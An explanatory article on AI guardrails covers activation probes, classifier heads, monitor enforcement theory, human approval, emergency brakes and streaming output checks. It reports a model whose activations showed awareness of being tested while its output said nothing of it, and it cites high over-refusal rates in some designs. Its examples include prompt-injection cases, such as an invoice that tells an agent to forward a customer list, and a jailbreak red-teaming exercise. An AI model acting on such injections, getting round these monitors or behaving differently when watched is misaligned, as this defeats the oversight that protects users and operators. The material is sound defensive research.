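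Although the probe needs little compute, it did better than a small classifier and almost as well as a larger one based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The team set every detector to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, then tested them on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain dangerous information. The probe worked best with activations from all layers. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests, a serious drawback for a guardrail that chemists and biologists would encounter every day.

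### What broke when probes met long inputs

Averaging works well over 16 tokens but can fail badly over a whole document. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind had this problem with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team trained most of its probes on short prompts, because long ones made training much harder, and tested them on prompts that also contained large amounts of ordinary code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

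The simplest probe averages the scores of all tokens in the prompt. Suppose 50 harmful tokens each score 10 and every other token scores −2. In a prompt of 200 tokens the average is 1, which is above zero and suggests an attack. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens it is −1.999, almost the same as the −2 for a prompt with no attack.

An attention probe should do better in principle, because it learns which tokens to weight more heavily. But it still averages over the whole prompt, and hundreds of thousands of small weights can outweigh a few large ones. A design called MultiMax avoids this dilution by taking only the highest score. The table shows how four designs performed on long prompts.

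| Probe design | How it combines the token scores | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Average of all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | Weighted average of all tokens | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | Highest score for each of several learned measures | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Selected design | Highest weighted average over any 10 neighbouring tokens | 3.03% | 1.23% |

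MultiMax caught almost every long attack but also flagged nearly 8% of the harmless prompts. The longer a prompt is, the more likely the probe is to give at least one harmless token a high score. The selected design requires several neighbouring tokens to score high together, which limits these false positives without diluting the signal from a short harmful passage.

These results also depended on the thresholds, which Kramár and colleagues chose on separate, shorter prompts by minimising a weighted average of the error rates. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless question about cybersecurity. A company that provides security tools might well choose different weights, because most of its traffic would be such harmless questions.

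Training on long prompts could also have solved the problem. An attention probe trained this way missed only 1.34% of the long attacks, but its training took 22 times the resources. The selected design achieved a similar result after training on short prompts.

Long inputs can also cause problems for guardrails that don't use probes. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted to act as a judge, missed 55% of the long attacks, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6%. The new probe design still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation. The study covers only inputs, mainly in cybersecurity, and its error bars are too wide to rank the best designs. But the difference between missing 88% and 3% of long attacks is large enough to show that how a probe combines its scores matters a great deal. Google has since put probes based on this work into production.

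### Translating activations into text

A probe can detect only the property its developers trained it to find. Some newer tools instead describe the content of an activation in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one such tool, built from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

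When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool helped reveal cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although its output did not mention this. A guardrail that read only the output would have missed this.

A guardrail that used these descriptions at runtime would need a further step, such as a language-model judge, to turn each one into a verdict. An error in either the description or the judgment could make the verdict wrong. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or understandable, so a description might help with the reconstruction and still mislead a reader. For now, such descriptions seem better suited to flagging a suspicious case for someone to review than to blocking an action or clearing a model on their own.

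In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explained why Anthropic considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. As models become more capable, more of their thinking may not appear in their written reasoning, and monitors that read only text would then catch fewer problems.

Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A judge that relies on a model's written reasoning will therefore have less evidence to assess.

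### Adding a risk category with a small head

An operator who discovers a new kind of risk can add a rule to a judge's policy, but the judge may misapply it or be too slow for heavy traffic. Retraining a whole guardrail is expensive and may change how it handles the risks it already covers. SingGuard-NSFA's alternative is to train a small classifier, called a head, on top of a model that otherwise stays the same.

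The Ant Group team first trained language models of 0.8 to 9 billion parameters to analyse risks to agents, then froze their parameters. The frozen model processes each text once and produces a vector at the last token. Each classifier, or head, passes this vector through a single layer of 64 units and returns a probability for one category of risk. The standard version has five heads for requests and two for responses.

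Because the heads work independently, several can flag the same text. In one example, a request meant to make an agent steal passwords and send them to an outside address scored above 97% for prompt injection, information theft and dangerous operations, but only 0.03% for malicious code. The operator can set a separate threshold for each category.

To add a category, a developer collects harmful and harmless examples, runs them through the frozen model and trains one new head on the resulting vectors. The existing heads share no trainable parameters with the new one, so their scores don't change. For a model whose vectors have 4,096 entries, such as Llama Guard 3, a head has roughly 260,000 weights, compared with 8 billion in the model.

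Preparing the examples takes more work than training the heads. For its own categories, the team had 74 language models write pairs of risky and harmless texts with similar wording, so that a head could not rely on a few suspicious words. The team also trained each head on examples of other risks and on ordinary harmless text. An operator with a new internal rule may have only a few real violations to use as examples, in which case a written policy is more practical.

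The team tested the method by adding a head for hate speech, violence, sexual content and self-harm, which the original categories exclude. The new head's F1 scores were 86.5% for requests and 87.1% for responses, both within one percentage point of the best model's. This suggests that the frozen model had learned something about risk in general. But hate and violence are common subjects in most language models' training data, and the vectors might contain less useful information for a head that checks an obscure industry rule.

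The method also worked on Meta's guardrail, Llama Guard 3. The team froze the model and trained heads for the team's own categories on top of it. On the main test of requests, recall rose from 53% to 94% and F1 from 68% to 85%. Precision, calculated from these figures, fell from 95% to about 78%, so the heads caught far more attacks but also raised more false alarms. The team had trained the heads on the test's categories, whereas Meta had built Llama Guard 3 for a different list. The result is good evidence that heads can extend an existing guardrail, but it doesn't show that either guardrail is better in general.

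A head and a probe use similar mathematics, but a head of this kind reads the activations of the guardrail's own model, while a probe reads those of the protected model. A company that rents its chatbot's model can therefore use SingGuard-NSFA, although it has to pay for the extra model's computation. The system checks one text at a time, so it cannot detect a threat that develops over a conversation or a series of actions. It has 185 types of risk but, by the team's own count, covers only 8 of the 17 threats to agents listed by the security organisation OWASP.

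### Hybrids

A guardrail can combine techniques to reach a single verdict. For the spending limit in the previous section, a language model could extract the monthly price and the length of the contract from a supplier's offer. A fixed rule could then work out the total and compare it with the limit. The calculation is certain, but the model may extract a wrong figure, so the system should keep the passage each figure came from.

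A system can also combine scores. Anthropic's final design uses a weighted average of the totals from the probe and a separate classifier:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the combined score is 0.65, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.66. A strong signal from one detector can partly make up for a weak one from the other. In production, the classifier runs only when the probe's score is high enough to justify the extra computation.

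Averaging helps most when the detectors make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of the probe and a classifier were less correlated than those of two classifiers, and that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. They chose the weights for this comparison on the same data they used for testing, which usually makes results look better than they are. But equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the classifier, so the choice of weights probably explains little of the improvement.

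Combining scores makes a verdict harder to explain. An operator can point to the fixed rule that blocked a message, but a weighted average of two scores gives the user no reason they could understand or challenge.

### Text-only and multimodal guardrails

The same techniques apply to images, but the guardrail needs a model that can process images. A text-only guardrail can check an image only after other software has described it or extracted its text, and the guardrail cannot check any details lost in that step.

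A guardrail also needs to check text and images together, because the two can be harmless on their own and harmful in combination. For example, a user might upload a photograph of a neighbour's burglar alarm and ask how to switch it off. The photograph shows nothing forbidden, and the same question would be harmless with a picture of the user's own alarm clock. SingGuard assesses text and images jointly for this reason, and the team's benchmark includes such cases.

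The benchmark also tests for excessive caution. About 68% of its 54,340 samples with images are harmless but sensitive, such as medical or artistic pictures. A guardrail that blocked every naked body would catch the pornography but also wrongly block harmless medical and artistic nudity.

A robot's guardrail may need an image of the surroundings to judge an ordinary command. The guardrail in *EMBGuard* (2026) receives the robot's next proposed action and a camera image taken just before it. It returns a verdict and, if the action is risky, the type of risk and the hazard. "Start the microwave" is usually a safe instruction, but not if the camera shows a metal fork inside.

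## What a guardrail does after its verdict

When the bank's guardrail found the balance in the draft, it replaced the reply with a message pointing to the secure app. It could instead have returned an error, deleted the number, held the reply for an employee or only logged the problem. The same verdict can lead to any of these actions, but they have different consequences for the customer and the bank.

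The first version of the CSIRO taxonomy lists sixteen actions: block, filter, flag, modify, validate, prioritise, rate limit, parallel calls, retry, fall back, human intervention, defer, isolate, simulate, redundancy and log. The final version has thirteen. Shamsujjoha and colleagues dropped prioritise, rate limit, simulate and log, and added evaluate, as when one agent has another assess its results. Dropping log is odd, because the final version still lists traceability as a quality attribute and describes it as keeping detailed logs. The paper also describes guardrails that can cut off operations that run too long, but the taxonomy has no action for this and lists execution time only as a target.

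Validate, evaluate and simulate are ways of reaching a verdict, so the system still has to act afterwards. The table groups the two versions' other fourteen actions by effect.

| Effect | Actions | Example | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Block, isolate | Reject a harmful prompt | The user gets no answer, or an agent leaves a task half done |
| Change | Filter, modify | Remove personal data from a reply | The reply loses something the user needed, perhaps without any sign of it |
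| Delay or ask | Defer, rate limit, prioritise, human intervention | Hold medical advice until a person approves it | The user waits, and a reviewer may have to spend time on the case |
| Recover | Retry, fall back, parallel calls, redundancy | Return to the previous step of a workflow | The system does extra work and may replace a good result with a worse one |
| Record | Flag, log | Mark an unusual transaction for review | Someone reads an unnecessary entry |

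When a guardrail misses a harm, the operator's choice of action makes little difference to the damage, because the action never runs. Logging is the exception if it covers every request, since someone can still find the harm later. A correct verdict can also fail to prevent harm if the action is too weak, for example if the guardrail flags a transaction without stopping it, or retries a step after an email has already been sent.

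The cost of a false alarm affects how suspicious a case must be before the guardrail should act. Suppose a harmful payment costs a company €950, wrongly blocking a harmless one costs €50, and a review costs €5 and always gives the right answer. If p is the probability that a payment is harmful, the expected costs are

allow: 950p  block: 50(1 − p)  review: 5

Without a reviewer, the company should block payments when p is above 5%. With a reviewer, it should allow payments below about 0.5%, send those between 0.5% and 90% to the reviewer and block the rest. Review is cheaper than blocking, so the company can check payments that look only slightly suspicious.

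The policy may rule out some of these choices. Shamsujjoha and colleagues distinguish hard guardrails, which enforce critical legal, ethical or safety standards without exception, from soft guardrails, which can adjust to the situation. Asking a person for an exception therefore makes sense only under a soft guardrail.

### What a guardrail can enforce by stopping a run

A guardrail that can only stop things cannot enforce some rules, however accurate its verdicts are. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors, such as firewalls, that watch the steps of an ordinary program and halt it when it is about to break a rule.

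Suppose a program must not send messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to store whether the program has read a file. Before the first read, it allows every step. After that, it halts the program if the program tries to send a message. The same rule could apply to an agent with access to a company's files.

Schneider showed that a halting monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions. Let P(σ) mean that the run σ obeys the rule.

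- Whether a run obeys the rule depends on that run alone.
- Later steps cannot repair a violation. If P(τ) is false for a partial run τ, it is false for every continuation of τ.
- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps. If P(σ) is false, P is already false for the first i steps of σ, for some number i.

The second condition is necessary because a program may stop at any time, including before a later step can repair a violation that the monitor let through. Computer scientists call a rule that meets all three conditions a safety property, a technical term unrelated to harmful content.

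Equal treatment of job applicants fails the first condition if each application counts as one run, because checking it requires other applicants' results. Schneider's own example of an unenforceable rule is that a seller must deliver a service once a customer has paid for it. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else after payment, but it cannot make the seller deliver. If the seller does nothing, the monitor has no step to stop, and the seller might still deliver later.

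A monitor cannot enforce even a safety property if halting the program would not prevent the violation. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. The violation happens at a definite moment, but time keeps passing even if the monitor halts the program. For the same reason, a guardrail can end an agent's task after 30 seconds but cannot guarantee an answer within 30 seconds.

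An operator can sometimes replace an unenforceable aim with a stricter rule. "No confidential information may leak" is hard to enforce exactly, because whether a message reveals a file's contents depends partly on what the program would have sent if the file had been different. The rule against sending anything after reading a file prevents such leaks, but it also stops an agent from emailing a hotel after reading a travel policy. The rule works only if the monitor recognises every way of sending a message, which for an agent includes web forms, as the false tip to the Philadelphia police showed.

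### What changing the steps adds

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) extended Schneider's analysis to monitors that can change what a program does. To be sound, a monitor must let out only what obeys the rule. To be transparent, it must preserve the meaning of any run that already obeys the rule. A monitor that blocked every step would be sound if the rule allowed doing nothing, but it would not be transparent.

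They compared halting monitors with three more powerful kinds:

- A suppression monitor can drop a step. Suppose users must log in securely, and a program tries an insecure login first. The monitor drops that attempt. If a secure login follows, nothing is lost, because the secure login alone has the same effect.
- An insertion monitor can add a step. On a San Francisco cable car, a passenger must show a ticket before or after boarding. If a passenger boards without having shown one, the monitor inserts the step of showing it. If the passenger also shows it later, the repetition does no harm.
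- An edit monitor can do both. Suppose a shopper who takes apples must pay for them. The monitor holds back the taking until the payment comes, then releases both steps together.

A monitor that can only halt cannot properly enforce a rule that shoppers must pay for the apples they take. If it halts a shopper who has taken apples but not yet paid, it may stop an honest purchase, and if it lets the shopper continue, the payment may never come. Filtering, modifying and deferring can therefore enforce rules that blocking cannot.

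In principle, an edit monitor can enforce any rule that applies to individual runs of finite length. It holds back steps until the run so far obeys the rule, then releases them. But many programs need the result of one step before taking the next. Ligatti and colleagues proved that if the monitor must immediately pass on each step of a run that obeys the rule, and the program can take any steps in any order, all four kinds of monitor can enforce only safety properties.

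An agent usually needs results immediately. For example, it has to read what a search returned before it can decide what to do next. Holding actions back is more practical at the end of a task. A guardrail could collect an agent's outgoing emails, check them together and then send all or none of them. A guardrail that inserts steps must also be able to perform them, which it may not be if a step requires a password.

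These proofs assume that the monitor always correctly determines whether a run obeys the rule. A guardrail based on a classifier or a language-model judge sometimes gets this wrong, so the results are an upper limit on what its actions could achieve.

### TRIAD: giving the agent a chance to revise its plan

A guardrail that blocks a suspicious plan may also block useful work. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some invoices, and one invoice contains a prompt injection telling the agent to forward the company's customer list. Stopping the agent protects the list, but the user gets no summary.

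Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, present TRIAD, a framework that gives the agent feedback and lets it try again. They published it in June 2026. It works as follows:

1. The agent writes a plan for its next step and proposes a tool call.
2. The guardrail, a language model with 9 billion parameters called Tri-Guard, reads the user's task, the history so far, the proposed step and the list of available tools. It writes an assessment and chooses "proceed", "update" or "refuse".
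3. If it chooses "proceed", the system runs the tool call. If it chooses "refuse", the agent writes a refusal and the task ends. If it chooses "update", the system adds the assessment to the agent's context, and the agent writes a new plan for the guardrail to check.
4. After three updates at the same step, the run ends without executing the latest plan.

In practice only the first two revisions can lead to a tool call, because the run ends before the guardrail checks the third.

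Tri-Guard was trained on 5,288 records of agents carrying out tasks, with written feedback from GPT-5.4. Harmless runs were labelled "proceed", and tasks that were harmful from the start were labelled "refuse". Runs in which a prompt injection had diverted the agent from a legitimate task were labelled "update", because the original task was still worth completing.

TRIAD was tested on Agent Security Bench, which pairs 51 harmless tasks with 40 attacker instructions to make 2,040 cases. The instructions appeared either in the user's request or in a tool's response. An attack counted as successful as soon as the agent used the attacker's tool, even if it later backed out. The table gives averages over both kinds of attack and four agents, based on Qwen3-32B, Kimi-2.5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5.1.

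| Set-up | Successful attacks | Original tasks completed | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 74.4% | 28.5% | 5.3% |
| TRIAD with the base model, before training | 5.5% | 26.4% | 56.9% |
| TRIAD with Tri-Guard | 10.4% | 68.6% | 20.4% |

With the untrained base model, TRIAD stopped most attacks, but the agents completed slightly fewer tasks than without a guardrail because they refused so often. Letting agents revise their plans was therefore not enough, and the guardrail also had to be trained to recognize when a task was worth saving. This training nearly doubled the share of attacks that succeeded, from 5.5% to 10.4%. That trade-off may be worthwhile for an agent that drafts summaries, but probably not for one that makes irreversible payments.

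Of 1,885 cases in which Tri-Guard first chose "update", 93.4% reached "proceed" or "refuse" after one revision, 4.1% did so after two, and 2.5% reached the limit on revisions. With Qwen3-32B as the agent, Tri-Guard still raised the average time per step from 1.88 to 6.98 seconds, because it checks every step even if the plan is harmless.

The team also tested TRIAD on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests and similar harmless ones. The average harm score, which measures how much of the harmful tasks the agents completed, fell from 47.8 to 13.1 out of 100, but the agents refused about 16% of the harmless tasks, up from less than 2% without a guardrail. For GPT-5.1, which already refused most harmful requests, the combined score for helpfulness and safety fell from 80.3 to 79.7. An operator whose agent is already cautious may therefore gain little from TRIAD against openly harmful requests,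 although TRIAD still reduced successful prompt injections against GPT-5.1.

All these tests used simulated tools and known kinds of attack. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that new or more complex attacks may be harder to handle. The injected instruction also stays in the agent's context after a revision, so the guardrail has to keep checking later steps.

Schneider had considered a similar idea for ordinary programs, in which the monitor would notify the program of a violation and let it choose another step. He concluded that adding this option to a monitor that can already halt the program would not let it enforce more rules. Without the power to halt, the monitor could enforce fewer, because some rules leave the program no acceptable next step. TRIAD's feedback helps agents finish more tasks, but the system must still be able to end the run when the agent cannot produce an acceptable plan.

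### Human approval and its limits

Shamsujjoha and colleagues consider automatic guardrails useful against threats that need an immediate response, and human review essential in high-stakes settings such as finance. Real reviewers are sometimes unavailable and sometimes wrong, although the payment example above assumed otherwise.

One limit is the queue. Suppose requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour, and one reviewer can handle an average of μ an hour. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from request to decision is

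1 / (μ − λ) hours.

A reviewer who can handle 30 requests an hour and receives 24 takes 10 minutes on average to return a decision. At 28 requests an hour, about 17% more, the average rises to 30 minutes. At 30 or more, the queue keeps growing. Agents can produce requests at that rate, including at night. The operator has to decide in advance whether an unanswered request fails open or closed.

Reviewer fatigue is harder to measure. If one request in 200 is harmful, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it is right 99.5% of the time. An operator can mix in harmful test requests and count how many the reviewer catches. The operator can also let fixed rules handle routine cases, so that more of the requests left for the reviewer deserve attention.

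Reviewers may also see too little context. A reviewer asked "Submit this form?" would not have spotted the problem with the false tip to the Philadelphia police without seeing the full text, its destination and the agent's task. The agent's own summary is a poor substitute, because an agent that has followed a prompt injection may describe its action misleadingly. An approval should apply only to the exact action shown. If the agent then changes the recipient or the amount, the guardrail should request approval again.

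An alternative is to let the agent work and give a person the power to interrupt it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote in a post on 10 October 2026 that an authorised person should always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task, according to NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI*. The Vanguard USA's *Nadella says AI models need an emergency brake* describes the post as his personal view and notes that it announces no product or company policy and names no specific technology. Microsoft's AI researchers had published guiding tenets on 14 September, which say that nobody should engineer models to escape human control.

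Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* explains that such a brake does not depend on the model recognising its own mistake. Nadella also wants the controls to be outside the model. Schneider similarly required in 2000 that the monitored program be unable to tamper with the monitor.

An action that needs approval waits until someone allows it, whereas an agent with an emergency brake keeps acting until someone stops it. The brake avoids a queue of actions awaiting approval, but it works only if a person or an automatic alarm notices the problem in time. An agent can send an email in a second, so a brake is more likely to prevent later bad emails than the first one. Requiring approval is therefore safer for actions that cannot be undone.

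Stopping an agent halfway can also cause harm, for example if it has cancelled a customer's old insurance but not yet bought the new policy. Pausing the agent is then better than shutting it down, because its state is kept while someone decides whether to finish the task or reverse it.

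## Placement before, during and after a model call

The bank's chatbot ran one check on the customer's message before the model call and another on the draft answer afterwards. Only the second check could find the account balance, because the message asked for it but didn't contain it. Even in a system that calls its model only once, a check's position affects what it can detect, how long the user waits, and how much of a harmful answer the user sees before the guardrail stops it.

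### What a check can see at each position

| What the check reads | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | The request and, if the system supplies them, earlier messages | Instructions hidden in retrieved documents; anything harmful that the model will add |
| Retrieved documents | The search results, before the model reads them | What the model will do with them; harm that comes from the request or from the model's own knowledge |
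| Activations | The model's internal numbers for everything it has read and written so far | Text the model has not yet written; risks the check never learned to detect |
| Partial answer | The words so far | A harmful ending, or a later sentence that makes the passage harmless |
| Finished answer alone | The complete text | The question it answers |
| Finished answer with its prompt | The question and the reply | The source documents, unless the system adds them; facts outside the exchange |

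A check on the prompt can reject a request before the model processes it. But it has to predict harm from the request alone, and a question about a drug's lethal dose may come from a nurse or from someone planning to poison a person. Wang and colleagues describe prompt checks that first summarise what the user seems to want and then judge that summary, because a harmful request can look harmless.

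Some developers prefer to leave doubtful prompts to a later check. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, on a family of guard models from Alibaba, found that public test sets disagree more about which prompts are unsafe than about which answers are. They suspect that some test sets are built to let borderline prompts through, on the assumption that the model will answer safely, while others are built to block them before they reach the model.

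Retrieved documents need their own check. In the bank example, the search returned the customer's account record, which a check on the customer's message would not cover. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, for instance, has input guardrails intended for user input. A check between the search and the model could remove the account record, or a web page that contains a prompt injection. It could also remove a page that the model needed, and the user might not notice that the answer was worse.

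A check on activations covers the prompt, the documents and the answer so far, because the model processes all of them as one sequence. *PGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail from Alibaba that reads activations from several of the model's layers. The guardrail can judge the prompt before the answer begins and then score the answer as the model writes it. On a model with 122 billion parameters, it added between 0.82% and 2.26% to the total response time. Like the probes described earlier, it requires access to the model's internals.

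A check that runs after the answer is complete has the full text but may still lack context. For example, "Yes, you can mix them" is safe advice if the user asked about flour and baking powder, but dangerous if they asked about bleach and ammonia. Llama Guard therefore takes the prompt as input along with the answer. Even then, a check cannot verify from the exchange alone that a citation is correct or that the user is the account's owner.

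### Sequential, parallel and streamed checks

Suppose the bank's input check takes 50 milliseconds, the model needs 6 seconds to write its answer, and the output check takes 200 milliseconds. If the system runs these steps in sequence and holds the answer until the end, the customer sees nothing for

0.05 + 6 + 0.2 = 6.25 seconds.

The input check could instead run in parallel with the model. Here that saves only 50 milliseconds, but it would save 3 seconds on every request if the check used a judge that reasons for that long before giving its verdict.

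The disadvantage is that the model does unnecessary work on requests the check then rejects. Much of this work may go into reading the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a sample of 1,000 exchanges with Anthropic's chatbot, the average input had about 19,300 tokens and the average answer about 600.

OpenAI's toolkit runs input checks in parallel with the model by default, so the model may already have used tokens or run tools by the time a check fails. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends waiting for the check if starting the model would be too costly or risky, and running both in parallel if speed matters more.

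A parallel check protects the user only if the system holds back the answer until the check finishes. Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses, offers a mode that does this. If the check finishes before the model produces its first words, the user notices no delay.

The output check causes a longer wait because it normally needs the whole answer. Most chatbots show an answer while the model is still writing it, and a guardrail can allow this by checking the answer in chunks. If the model completes the first chunk 0.6 seconds after the request and the check takes 0.1 seconds, the customer can start reading after about 0.7 seconds.

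| Arrangement | First text appears | Answer is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Input check, model and output check in sequence | 6.25 s | 6.25 s |
| Input check in parallel with the model, then output check | 6.2 s | 6.2 s |
| Input check, then a streamed answer with a check on each chunk | 0.7 s | About 6.15 s |

The last row assumes that the model keeps writing while the guardrail checks the previous chunk. If the model paused for each check, the checks would add 1.1 seconds to an eleven-chunk answer.

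*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of this overlap in a simulation that replayed recorded answers. The average answer had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds. A single check at the end added 36 milliseconds, while pausing to check every chunk added 576. Checking each chunk while the model wrote the next also added only 36 milliseconds, at writing speeds from 20 to 160 tokens per second.

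The overlap hides the checks completely, apart from the last one, as long as

c / v ≥ d

where c is the number of tokens in a chunk, v is the model's speed in tokens per second and d is the time for one check. At 160 tokens per second, the model needs 62.5 milliseconds for ten tokens, which leaves enough time. At 320 it needs only about 31, so the guard fell behind and the added delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds. The simulation used an average check time and therefore doesn't show what happens when a busy server makes some checks much slower.

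### Checking chunks before the user sees them

If a system streams its answer and the third chunk is harmful, the guardrail can withhold that chunk, but the user has already seen the first two. The app could delete them from the screen, but the user may already have read or copied them.

The system has to finish checking each chunk of a streamed answer before releasing it. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for running foundation models, does this by default, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters between checks. At that setting, an answer of 1,500 characters needs about 30 checks. With an interval of 500 characters, it would need three, and each check would have more new text to assess, but the user would wait longer for each chunk.

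The guardrail must also keep track of earlier chunks. If an account number starts in one chunk and ends in the next, neither chunk matches the bank's rule on its own. The simplest solution is to rescan the whole answer so far whenever a chunk arrives, but the work then grows roughly with the square of the answer's length. For n characters in chunks of c characters, the guardrail scans

c × (1 + 2 + … + n/c) ≈ n² / (2c)

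characters in total. For an answer of 16,384 characters in chunks of 64, that is about 2.1 million characters, or 128 times the length of the answer.

*Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) describes a matcher for fixed text patterns that tracks how much of each pattern has matched so far, so it reads every character only once. Frost proved that it always withholds the same chunk as a full rescan would, wherever the chunks begin and end, and the two methods gave the same result in all of about 200,000 test cases. For an answer of 16,384 characters in chunks of 64, the matcher took about 30 milliseconds, compared with 97 for rescanning. With chunks of 512 characters, rescanning was faster, at 12 milliseconds compared with 29, because larger chunks required far fewer rescans.

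Even an exact rule can be wrong about unfinished text. A rule against the word "cat" matches when a chunk ends with "cat", although the next chunk might begin with an "s" and make the word "cats". Frost's matcher blocks the chunk without waiting for the next one. It also withholds only the chunk that completes a pattern, so the first digits of an account number split across chunks may already be on the screen. To prevent this, the system would have to hold back any text that could be the start of a match.

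Holding text back also lets the model rewrite flagged text. Zhao and colleagues tested a system with a 40-token buffer. When the guard flagged the text, the system went back and had the model write a new version, up to five times. On a test set of mostly harmful prompts, the share of a small model's answers that a larger model judged safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. Users waited an average of 70 extra tokens because of the retries.

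### How a classifier judges an unfinished answer

*FreoStream* (2026) points out that a guardrail working during generation has no access to the tokens still to come. An answer that starts with the properties of a dangerous chemical, for example, might continue with safety advice or with instructions for making it. Developers can train the guardrail to predict whether the whole answer will be harmful, as Anthropic's 2025 classifier does, or to detect whether the text so far is already harmful, as Qwen3Guard does.

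In either case, the classifier's training data should include partial answers. Yu and colleagues first trained a guard only on complete answers, and on one public test set it caught 61% of the unsafe answers within two sentences. Adding partial answers to the training data raised this to 89%.

As with probes, frequent checks increase the risk of stopping a harmless answer. Suppose a guardrail checks a harmless answer 16 times, with a 0.5% chance of a mistake each time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is

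1 − 0.995¹⁶ ≈ 7.7%.

Mistakes about the same answer tend to occur together, so the real figure would probably be lower. Yu and colleagues' finished guard wrongly flagged 7.4% of harmless answers at some point, averaged over five safety test sets. The rate on a chatbot's everyday traffic could be quite different.

### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues presented a system to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate example prompts and answers from it. They also translated and paraphrased the examples for variety, and added harmless text from contractors. They then trained one classifier for prompts and another for answers on this material.

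The output classifier reads the answer without the prompt. It scores the answer at every token, and the system stops the stream when the score exceeds a threshold. Some answers make sense only alongside their prompts, so the team trained the input classifier to block prompts that ask for them.

In training, every partial answer had the same label as the complete one. Let y = 1 mean that the complete answer is harmful. After the first k tokens, the classifier estimates

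p(y = 1 | t₁, …, t_k).

A stopped stream cannot resume, so the highest score so far matters more than the latest one. Suppose a harmless answer receives scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.6. The system would stop the answer at the second token, even though the final score is low.

The team therefore trained the classifier on its highest score so far, which penalised the 0.7 in such cases. Training this way from the start could be unstable, because each example then corrected the score at only one token. They therefore began with the score at each token and gradually shifted to the highest score so far.

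Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and an estimated 183 actively took part. Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that would work on nearly all forbidden questions in the field. No submission obtained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. When the answers had to be about as detailed as that model's, no participant obtained more than six, even across all their submissions. However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for normal use.

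One submission initially seemed to succeed on all ten questions. The classifier had flagged the harmful text, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through. A streaming guardrail therefore needs tests of both the classifier and the software that releases the text.

An improved version in the same paper added far fewer refusals and much less computation, but the participants did not attack it. It used smaller classifiers, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and covered only chemical weapons. On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, and it needed an estimated 23.7% more computation. In automated tests, fewer than 5% of jailbreak attempts succeeded, compared with 86% without the classifiers.

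The computation figure is based on token prices and assumes that the output classifier reads each answer after it is complete. At the average lengths given above, prompts make up about 97% of the tokens the two classifiers read. The input check therefore accounts for most of the extra computation, although the output check is the one that has to keep up with the stream. Anthropic has since reduced the computation by first running a probe that needs little of it.

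Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the system stopped harmful answers early enough. It blocked 96.7% of 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts. But in 117 cases (1.17% of the total), the text before the stop was already harmful, according to a language model that compared it with an unrestricted answer. Holding back the whole answer would have avoided these leaks.

### Qwen3Guard and verdicts on single tokens

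Qwen3Guard has a generative version, which classifies complete texts, and a streaming version, which labels each token as safe, controversial or unsafe. The streaming version receives the user's prompt at the same time as the protected model does, and then each token of the answer as the model produces it.

To train the streaming version, Zhao and colleagues had to find where each harmful answer became harmful. They cut the answer off after each token and had several language models continue it. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, that token became a candidate for the starting point. But some models produce harmful text after almost any opening, so another model also judged the cut-off text without a continuation. The researchers took the first token where both tests were positive as the start of the harm, and gave it and every later token the same label.

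In use, the guard flags an answer only after two unsafe or controversial tokens in a row, so a single misleading token cannot trigger a flag. To measure how quickly the guard detects such content, people marked the sentence where each of 813 answers first became unsafe or controversial. The guard's first flag fell within that sentence in almost 86% of cases.

It was slower on 569 samples that also included the model's written reasoning, where it detected the problem within 128 tokens (roughly 100 English words) in about 67% of cases. That is a lot of text if the app shows the reasoning to users.

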